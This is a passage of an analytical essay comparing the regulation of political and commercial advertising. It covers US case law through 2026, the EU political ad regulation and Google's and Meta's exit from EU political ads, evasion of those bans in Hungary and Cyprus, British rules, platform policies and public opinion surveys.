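Justice Clarence Thomas thinks the law gives sellers too little protection. In a 1996 case about a ban on advertising liquor prices, he wrote that he saw no philosophical or historical basis for treating commercial speech as less valuable. He objected in particular to governments keeping people ignorant to steer what they buy. The legal scholar Martin Redish has argued since 1971 that people exercise self-government in private life as well as in politics, so information about a purchase can serve the same purpose as information about a candidate. He also points out that politicians have selfish motives too. Coase attacked the distinction on economic grounds. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Pacific Legal Foundation in Support of Petitioner* (Blevins, 2026), a filing from a libertarian law firm, argues that the separate test for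 commercial speech conflicts with the First Amendment's basic principles.

Equal treatment would make misleading commercial claims harder to stop. To prove fraud outside advertising, the government must show an intent to deceive as well as a false statement. If judges applied that standard to sellers, a yogurt company that sincerely believed a poor study could keep promising fewer colds. Redish and Thomas can reply that governments could still prosecute deliberate fraud, but it would be hard to prove that most misleading health claims were deliberate.

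Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, fears that judges have already gone too far in favor of sellers. *The Lochnerized First Amendment and the FDA* (Kapczynski, 2018) alludes to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. She sees free speech coming to be used in a similar way against economic regulation, and cites Justice Stephen Breyer's warning, in his *Sorrell* dissent, that the ruling opened a "Pandora's Box" of challenges to ordinary rules.

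Others would restrict campaigns more. In 2020 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, proposed a ban on targeting online political ads by anything narrower than a broad area such as a state or a congressional district, but Congress never passed it. The ban would not have required anyone to decide whether an ad was true, so the argument about incumbents has less force against it. However, it applied only to political ads, which invites strict scrutiny, and it left commercial advertisers free to use the same tools.

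### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Federal appeals courts disagree about how far *Sorrell* changed the law on commercial ads, according to FIRE, a free speech organisation. The Sixth Circuit held in 2020 that the four-step test applies only to rules that ignore an ad's content, which would expose many advertising laws to strict scrutiny. The Third Circuit kept the four-step test in 2025.

The Second Circuit did the same in November 2025, when it upheld a New York law that stops shops selling supplements to children if the makers market them for weight loss or muscle building. In *CRN Petitions U.S. Supreme Court to Review New York Law*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement makers' trade group that lost the case, objects that the judges relied partly on "common sense" where they should have demanded evidence. The group took its case to the U.S. Supreme Court in March 2026,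 according to the Court's docket for *Council for Responsible Nutrition v. Letitia James* (2026). If its view prevailed, states would need proof that a restriction works before they could limit what bookmakers or supplement makers advertise, and the companies often hold the data needed for that proof.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave campaigns more freedom on 30 June 2026. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), it voted six to three to strike down limits on what a party may spend on ads that it plans with its candidates. Parties could already spend without limit on ads they planned alone. The limits varied with the office and the voting-age population, as the FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* explains, and the highest for a Senate race was about $4.1 million. That is less than 1% of the $600 million of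 advertising in this year's Texas Senate race. The ruling affects targeting because a party and its candidate can now plan all their ads together, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion lists the choice of which voters to target among the things they would naturally discuss.

In a second 2026 decision, the Supreme Court left in place guidance from the Federal Communications Commission that gives parties access to cheaper rates for political ads, as CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Republicans in fight over broadcast ad rates* (2026) reports. Commercial advertisers get no similar discount. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Congressional Committee v. Brown* (2026), the justices held that an appeals court had probably taken up the challenge too early, while the commission was still considering an objection. They did not decide whether the guidance was right.

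The June ruling also makes a ban on political targeting harder to defend. Kavanaugh wrote that the only legitimate reason for limiting campaign money is to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it, and that "speculation does not suffice" to justify suppressing political speech. A court might accept other reasons for a targeting ban, since it is not a spending limit, but the state would still need evidence of harm. In the best available experiment, Allcott and colleagues detected no effect when Meta removed list-targeted ads.

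The same opinion strengthened the case for disclosure. Kavanaugh treated publishing who gives and spends money as a good alternative to limiting it. He dismissed the complaint that officials don't enforce the rules, reasoning that poor enforcement is no excuse for restricting speech. Enforcement had already become harder in the spring of 2025, when the Federal Election Commission fell below the four members it needs to open an investigation or write a rule.

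The Honest Ads Act would expand disclosure by requiring large platforms to keep a public file of the political ads they carry, with a description of each ad's audience. Congress has not passed it since it was introduced in 2017. Under such a law, the candidate could still make her false claim about yogurt, but her opponent could at least find the ad.

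## Limits on political targeting in Europe, in Britain and on the platforms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) is the kind of disclosure law that Congress has failed to pass, and it also limits which voters a campaign may target. Lawmakers adopted it in March 2024, and its rules on labels and targeting have applied since 10 October 2025.

The preamble gives much the same reasons as people who think political targeting is the worse kind, namely that campaigns can sort voters by their vulnerabilities, reach them when they are most sensitive to a message, and break up public debate by contacting only some of the electorate. Lawmakers were concerned about fairness and privacy as well as election results, so the small effects in the American experiments don't settle whether the lawmakers were right.

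### What a European campaign needs before it can target

An ad counts as political if a party, candidate, elected official or campaign group is behind it, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. An ad from anyone else counts if it is both likely and intended to influence a vote or the making of a law or regulation. For example, a mayoral candidate's ads generally count whatever they discuss, and an oil company's ads count when they campaign against a fuel tax.

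If the candidate is standing in a European city, she can use personal data to target her online ads only if the data controller collected it from the voters themselves, which rules out data brokers and the electoral roll. Each voter must also have explicitly agreed to the use of that data for political advertising, separately from any other consent. Even then, nobody may profile voters using sensitive data, such as their ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation or political opinions. Guessing someone's politics from the pages they visit counts as using sensitive data, whether or not the guess is right. The "Deterrence" group from 2016, which a campaign sorted partly by race, would break several of these rules.

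The candidate may not use the data of anyone she knows to be at least a year below voting age. Where people vote at 18, the rule protects those aged 16 and under.

Voters who refuse consent must be able to keep using the service without political ads, and refusing must be as easy as agreeing. Parties may still write to their members and newsletter subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as everyone gets the same message. A candidate who emails only the subscribers over sixty needs their consent.

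The restrictions also cover the delivery algorithm. If the candidate targets the whole city and lets the platform choose who sees her ad, the platform needs the same consent before it uses personal data to make that choice.

Who Targets Me, a British group that tracks political ads, had predicted in an earlier blog post that a consent rule would in practice ban targeting by online behaviour, because few people would opt in. If 3% of a city's 60,000 Facebook users agreed, a candidate could reach 1,800 people this way. The law still lets her buy space on a local newspaper's website, where the ad depends on the page rather than the reader.

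Every political ad must also carry a label and a notice that states who paid for it, how much they spent, where the money came from and which election it concerns. If the advertiser used targeting, the notice must describe the targeted groups and the kinds of data used. Breaking the disclosure rules can cost a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, and data protection authorities can fine companies for illegal targeting.

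### Rules for every European ad

The Digital Services Act, a broader EU law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024, sets the same rules for commercial and political ads. Platforms may not show anyone an ad based on a profile built from sensitive data, and may not use profiling to show ads to children. They must also disclose who paid for an ad and tell users the main reasons they are seeing it. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of all their ads, commercial as well as political.

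The table compares the two advertisers under both laws.

| What the advertiser does | Bicycle shop | Candidate for mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles people by religion, health or politics | Illegal on online platforms | Illegal |
| Targets people with data bought from a broker | Legal if it meets general data protection law | Illegal |
| Uploads its own list of email addresses | Legal if it meets general data protection law | Needs each person's explicit consent to political advertising |
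| Lets the platform decide who sees the ad | Legal if it meets general data protection law | Needs the same explicit consent |
| Advertises to someone it knows is 16 | Platforms may not use profiling | May not use the person's data at all |

European law therefore protects people from a candidate's targeting far more than from a casino's. Betting every night isn't on the list of sensitive data, although a regulator might treat clear evidence of addiction as health information. A casino can look for people who resemble its best customers if it complies with general data protection law, but a specific ban forbids a candidate to look for people who resemble her donors.

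### Why Google and Meta left

Google and Meta both withdrew from political advertising in the EU before the consent rule could be tested. Annette Kroeber-Riel (2024) announced in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that Google would stop running political ads there before the rules applied. She objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad for Google to identify such ads reliably at scale, that no good data existed on every local election in 27 countries, and that official guidance might arrive late. Google's ban began on 22 September 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

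Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the requirements "unworkable". Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it said would make ads less relevant to people. Meta's ban took effect on 6 October. Politicians can still post on both companies' platforms, but they can't pay to promote their posts.

The complaint about guidance was fair, because the European Commission published its guidelines on 8 October, two days before the rules applied (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*).

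The complaint about identifying political ads is weaker. Under the regulation, advertisers must declare whether an ad is political, and platforms have to act on a false declaration only when the error is obvious from the ad, the sponsor or the context. The companies that left the market also still have to identify political ads to enforce their own bans.

Meta's objection to the limits on delivery is more substantial, since its whole system runs on personal data. But it could have offered a simpler product, and SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* points out that withdrawing went beyond what the regulation required. Political ads were a small part of either company's revenue, so neither had much reason to rebuild anything for them.

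### The ads that kept running

Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026, was the hardest test of the bans. In the first nine months of 2025, the government, the ruling party Fidesz and their allies paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on political ads on Google and Meta, according to *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár of Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest.

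The official advertisers largely disappeared that autumn, but a pro-government group called the National Resistance Movement kept buying ads. One was an AI-generated cartoon in which a fox warned the animals along the river Tisza about a property tax. Tisza is also the name of the main opposition party, but Meta's system let the ad through. Another video showed the party's leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently.

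Between October and mid-February the group bought 94 ads for nine such videos. Meta eventually classed 89 of the ads as political, but by then the group had spent at least €148,000. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, while similar videos without paid promotion had between 14,000 and 57,000. View counts don't measure how many people watched or whether any votes changed, but these figures show that the money bought exposure the videos would not otherwise have had.

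By the election the group had bought 183 ads for at least €200,000, according to Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?*, published by the campaign group Liberties. That is roughly €33,000 a month, compared with about €1 million a month spent by the government and its allies before the bans. The comparison leaves out other groups and any ads the researchers missed, so it exaggerates the fall in spending. Still, the bans probably removed most of the spending, including the government's very large advantage, but left the least honest part.

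Meta removed ads one at a time and did little about the people buying them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok, or "Dog Adventures", that ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta classed all 121 ads as political. In 96% of cases, the page's operators relaunched the same video on the day the previous ad ended or the day after. Google did worse, removing none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported to it.

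Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that researchers in Cyprus searched the platforms' ad archives for the names of parties and all 753 candidates in the country's May 2026 parliamentary election. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned them since 2019. On Google they found one offending advertiser, with 15 ads.

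Many of the Meta ads came from candidates' official accounts. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the buyer was standing for election, and one candidate went on advertising after 19 violations. Google checks who its advertisers are, which stops a candidate who buys ads under her own name, but it did not stop Hungarian campaigners, whose recruitment ads Google filed under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles". A search for names would also miss an ad like the fox cartoon, so the Cypriot count for Google may be too low.

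Less than 1% of the Cypriot ads on Meta came down while they were running. After the researchers met Meta to discuss the ads, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. The researchers' project took two people about a month.

Some of the ads in Cyprus were anonymous and spread false claims about opinion polls just before the vote. Advertisers that evade the ban also avoid the identity check and the "Paid for by" line that Meta used to require, so voters may learn less about an illegal ad than they would have about a legal one. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* reported the same problem in Ireland.

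### Who lost the ads, and what replaced them

*What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, found that centre-left and centre-right parties had accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta in eight of the ten EU countries it examined.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the far-right AfD gained as a result. Before Germany's 2025 election, the party accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats about five times as much each. Who Targets Me thinks the loss of these ads probably helped shape the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, because the unpaid feeds that remain reward emotional posts, which suit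 the AfD.

That argument rests on what parties used to spend, not on any measured effect on votes, and spending exaggerates what the Greens lost. They spent €10 for every €1 the AfD spent, but at the prices that Bär and colleagues found for Germany's 2021 election, that would have bought them 360 showings for every 203 the AfD got, less than twice as many. The American experiments also suggest that a party loses few votes without the ads, at least in a contest where people already know the parties. The claim about the unpaid feeds may be right, but the feeds favoured such posts before the ban too.

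Campaigners in three German states that voted in September 2026 seemed to be coping with the limits. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) found that they were spending more on events, local newspapers, cinema ads and better videos. One analyst said that Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more election posters than at the last election, only partly because new parties were standing. A Green campaigner in Berlin said that people on the right have to see the left's posters, and vice versa. So some of the money moved from ads that only their targets saw to ads that everyone sees. However, Dachwitz did not ask the AfD, and campaigners have reason to sound as though they are coping.

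Many of them missed being able to reach people in one constituency. That fits AlgoSoc's analysis of 113 elections around the world. In the typical election, only about 7% of the money went on ads that combined three or more targeting criteria, and the most common choice was a single criterion, usually location. Fear of detailed profiling led to a law whose main practical result, once Google and Meta had left, was that a candidate for mayor could no longer pay them to show her ad to people in her own city.

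Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reports that parties in Estonia, which is preparing for a parliamentary election, are relying more on unpaid posts. An official of the conservative party Isamaa mentioned a colleague's popular gardening and cooking videos. Such posts reward entertaining politicians, an advantage that others could previously offset by buying ads.

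The public record of political ads also shrank when Google deleted seven years of European political ad history, according to AlgoSoc. Dutch advertisers began publishing their own disclosures before the October 2025 election, but of 65 campaigns that AlgoSoc tracked, only 43 named the media they had used. The liberal party D66 spent €2.4 million on a campaign without naming the media. The regulation provides for a single European archive of online political ads, but Arning was still pressing the Commission to build it after the Hungarian vote. In the United States, which has no such law, Meta's archive of political and social issue ads holds more than 18 million entries, according to Meta (2026).

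### Britain's line between television and the internet

The European regulation does not apply in Britain, where some media have stricter rules than others. Parliament has banned paid political advertising on television and radio, and parties get free broadcasts instead. The ban covers campaign groups too. In 2005 the charity Animal Defenders International wanted to run a television ad showing a girl in chains and then a chimpanzee in the same cage. The body that cleared ads for broadcast refused it because the charity's aims were political. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, partly because the majority thought television had a more immediate and powerful effect than the internet.

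The ban doesn't apply online, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025), a legal survey that dates from about 2019. British law caps what parties may spend on election campaigns, and the cost of online ads, targeting and campaign databases counts towards the cap. Since November 2023 online campaign material has also had to identify who is behind it.

The advertising industry's code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces, doesn't cover these ads either. It requires ads to be truthful but exempts those whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. If the yogurt company told British parents that a daily pot halves their child's risk of a cold, the ASA could order it to stop. If the candidate made the same claim in an election ad on Facebook, the ASA could not act on complaints. The industry adopted the full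 exemption in 1999, partly because rulings on election ads tended to come after the vote, a problem that also helped to end Ohio's law against campaign lies.

The exemption doesn't cover governments. In 2010 the ASA ruled that two press ads from the British energy department, which used nursery rhymes to warn about climate change, had overstated how certain scientists were about future weather. Public advertisers in Britain therefore have to meet a standard of truthfulness that parties campaigning for office do not.

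Britain limits some commercial ads more tightly than the Digital Services Act limits those of any European shop. Since 5 January 2026, food companies with at least 250 employees have not been allowed to pay for online ads for "less healthy" products at any hour, or to advertise them on television before 9 p.m. The rule covers products that fall into listed categories, such as crisps, sweets and sugary drinks, and score badly for fat, salt or sugar. Companies may still advertise their brands without showing such products. By contrast, a political party can pay to show British parents a false claim about its rival on Facebook.

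Parliament banned the food ads because of childhood obesity, a harm that builds up slowly and affects people with little experience of choosing for themselves. The ban also avoids the problem of incumbents judging their rivals' claims, because the rules depend on what the product contains.

The distinction between television and the internet is harder to defend. Britain bans political ads on television, where everyone, including rivals and journalists, would see them, but allows them online, where only the targets do. The better argument for the ban is that national television advertising is expensive, so the richest groups could buy far more of it if it were allowed. Online ads are cheap enough for small parties, and the spending cap limits the large ones.

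Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts a party's emails as marketing, so they need the recipient's consent, as a seller's emails do. The United States does not require consent for party emails. In 2021 the ICO fined the Conservative Party £10,000 for emailing 51 people who had not agreed to it.

### Google's and Meta's own rules

Outside the European Union, Google and Meta still sell political ads in many countries, but under rules they set themselves. According to 9to5Google, in November 2019 Google limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and location down to postal code, starting with the British election the following month. American campaigns could previously target ads using public voter records, or at people Google classed as left-leaning, right-leaning or independent. Campaigns can still choose which pages and videos their ads appear beside.

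Under these rules the bicycle shop can give Google its customer list and ask it to find similar people, but the candidate can't do the same with her voter file. No American law required Google to adopt the rules, and because Google is a private company, the First Amendment doesn't restrict it as it would a legislature.

Meta still lets American campaigns use voter files but stops them launching new ads in the last week before an election. Before the 2026 midterms, its freeze on new ads about social issues, elections or politics ran from 27 October to election day on 3 November. An ad could continue if at least one person had already seen it, according to *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026). Its buyer could change the budget, the bid and the end date, but not the content or the audience.

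Suppose a candidate's rival launched a Facebook ad on 26 October that falsely accused her of planning to close a hospital. He could spend more on it every day until the vote, but she couldn't buy a new Facebook ad to deny it. She would have to reply in a post, on television or through Google. The freeze on new political ads blocks false ads created in the last week, but it makes those launched just before harder to answer. It also favours campaigns with enough staff to prepare ads for every likely argument and show each one to somebody before the deadline. Commercial advertisers such as casinos are exempt and could launch new ads throughout the week.

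In several countries, including the United States and Britain, Meta also bans ads that discourage people from voting. That would stop a "Do So" campaign that openly called on people to stay at home. It probably wouldn't have stopped the "super-predators" ad, which attacked Hillary Clinton without mentioning whether to vote.

### Ads that are hard to classify

All these rules depend on somebody deciding which ads are political. The test in the European regulation is whether an ad has a "clear and substantial link" to a vote or a piece of legislation, judged by factors such as its sponsor, wording, timing and audience. If an oil company runs an ad praising its wind farms in an ordinary month, it is trying to improve its image, which the preamble treats as commercial. If it shows the same ad to people in the constituencies of undecided legislators in the week of a vote on fuel tax, the ad may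 well be political. The company would first have to make an honest declaration, but Google would still have to judge the ad from outside the company.

Meta instead defines political ads by subject, which makes ads easier to sort but catches more of them. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising on Meta's platforms, explains that the company counts ads that try to influence public opinion on important topics such as health and civil rights, as well as ads by political groups. Meta's European ban covers all of these, so it can exclude a charity that wants to change attitudes but is not trying to influence a law or an election. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* adds that government departments also lose out, because making videos that the algorithm promotes is no substitute for paid notices.

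The regulation exempts official information, including notices about how to vote, unless it is likely and intended to influence a vote or legislation. Hungary shows how much political messaging a government can present as official information. In October 2025 the Prime Minister's office ran ads for its "National Consultation", a survey that Krekó and Molnár call a tool for manufacturing consent. The ads described opponents as puppets of the West and warned of tax rises, but both Google and Meta classed them as non-political. The Hungarian party Fidesz bought more than 4,000 ads on Meta that invited people to join or interact with its online groups, each of which could pass as an ordinary group invitation.

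Shops that sell political goods also complicate the rules, since campaigns sell merchandise too. Until 2022, Google exempted some ads for products, services and news coverage from its election rules, according to its *Updates to Political Content Policy (May 2022)* (2022). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Update Shopping Ads Political Content Policy On April 16* (2026) reports that from April 2026 Google also required sellers of some political goods in nine countries, including the United States and Britain, to register as election advertisers before they could run shopping ads.

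In November 2026 Google exempted some ads featuring candidates or officeholders from election verification in the United States. An ad qualifies if it promotes a business's product or a legally established government programme and doesn't mention the person's office, party or campaign (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Adds Commercial Exemptions To US Election Advertising Policy*). The European rules make a similar exception, under which a politician's messages about their own business are likely to count as purely commercial.

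There is a good case for the exemption, because the bicycle shop's owner shouldn't have to register as an election advertiser to announce a sale on helmets if she stands for mayor. But the exemption also appears to free the ad from Google's targeting limits. If it does, she could show her face to a list of likely voters for three months before the election. A little-known candidate gains most from having people recognise her name, and the ad would achieve that without mentioning politics.

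The exemption for government programmes may matter more. A governor can appear in a taxpayer-funded ad for the state's health insurance scheme, while the challenger has no scheme to advertise. The ad can't mention that he is the governor, but most viewers will know. The rule therefore favours incumbents, whatever their party.

The distinction between political and commercial ads is still useful despite these cases, because most ads are clearly one or the other, and a regulator can often work with a rule that fails in borderline cases. But advertisers can present political ads as commercial ones, and those with the most to gain from doing so, such as the National Resistance Movement, will try hardest. They gain nothing by pretending to sell something when a rule applies to all ads, as the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling by religion or health does.

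### What people think about the two kinds

Surveys that ask the same people about both kinds of targeting have consistently found more opposition to the political kind. In *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (2012), Joseph Turow and colleagues asked about 1,500 American internet users which kinds of content they wanted tailored to their interests. Political ads were the least popular, with 86% opposed to tailoring, compared with 61% for ads for products and services and 46% for discounts. At least a quarter of respondents therefore objected to tailored political ads but not to tailored product ads.

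In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of American social media users, 52% said it was acceptable for platforms to use data about them to show ads for products and services, and 37% said the same about messages from political campaigns. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the lower opposition in 2018 doesn't show that people had become used to targeting.

Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States for *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021). In all three countries people objected to personalised political campaigning, and their views on personalisation and privacy differed little between left and right. Most people were more willing to accept personalised services than the collection of the data those services need.

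A 2024 study by Rens Vliegenthart and colleagues asked people in 25 countries to judge descriptions of political ads. Respondents found an ad more acceptable when it came from a party they liked and concerned an issue they cared about, and when it targeted people by general rather than individual characteristics. Some of the hostility to political targeting may therefore come from not wanting to hear from parties people oppose, which rules about data would not change.

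These surveys asked what people want or find acceptable, so they don't show that political targeting does more damage. They do give lawmakers some reason to treat it more strictly, since people can reasonably care how somebody tries to win their vote even if the attempt fails. They give much less reason to leave commercial targeting alone. In Turow's survey, a majority rejected tailored product ads too, and the questions grouped all products and services together. Someone who doesn't mind an ad for running shoes might object to one from a bookmaker that knows how often they bet.
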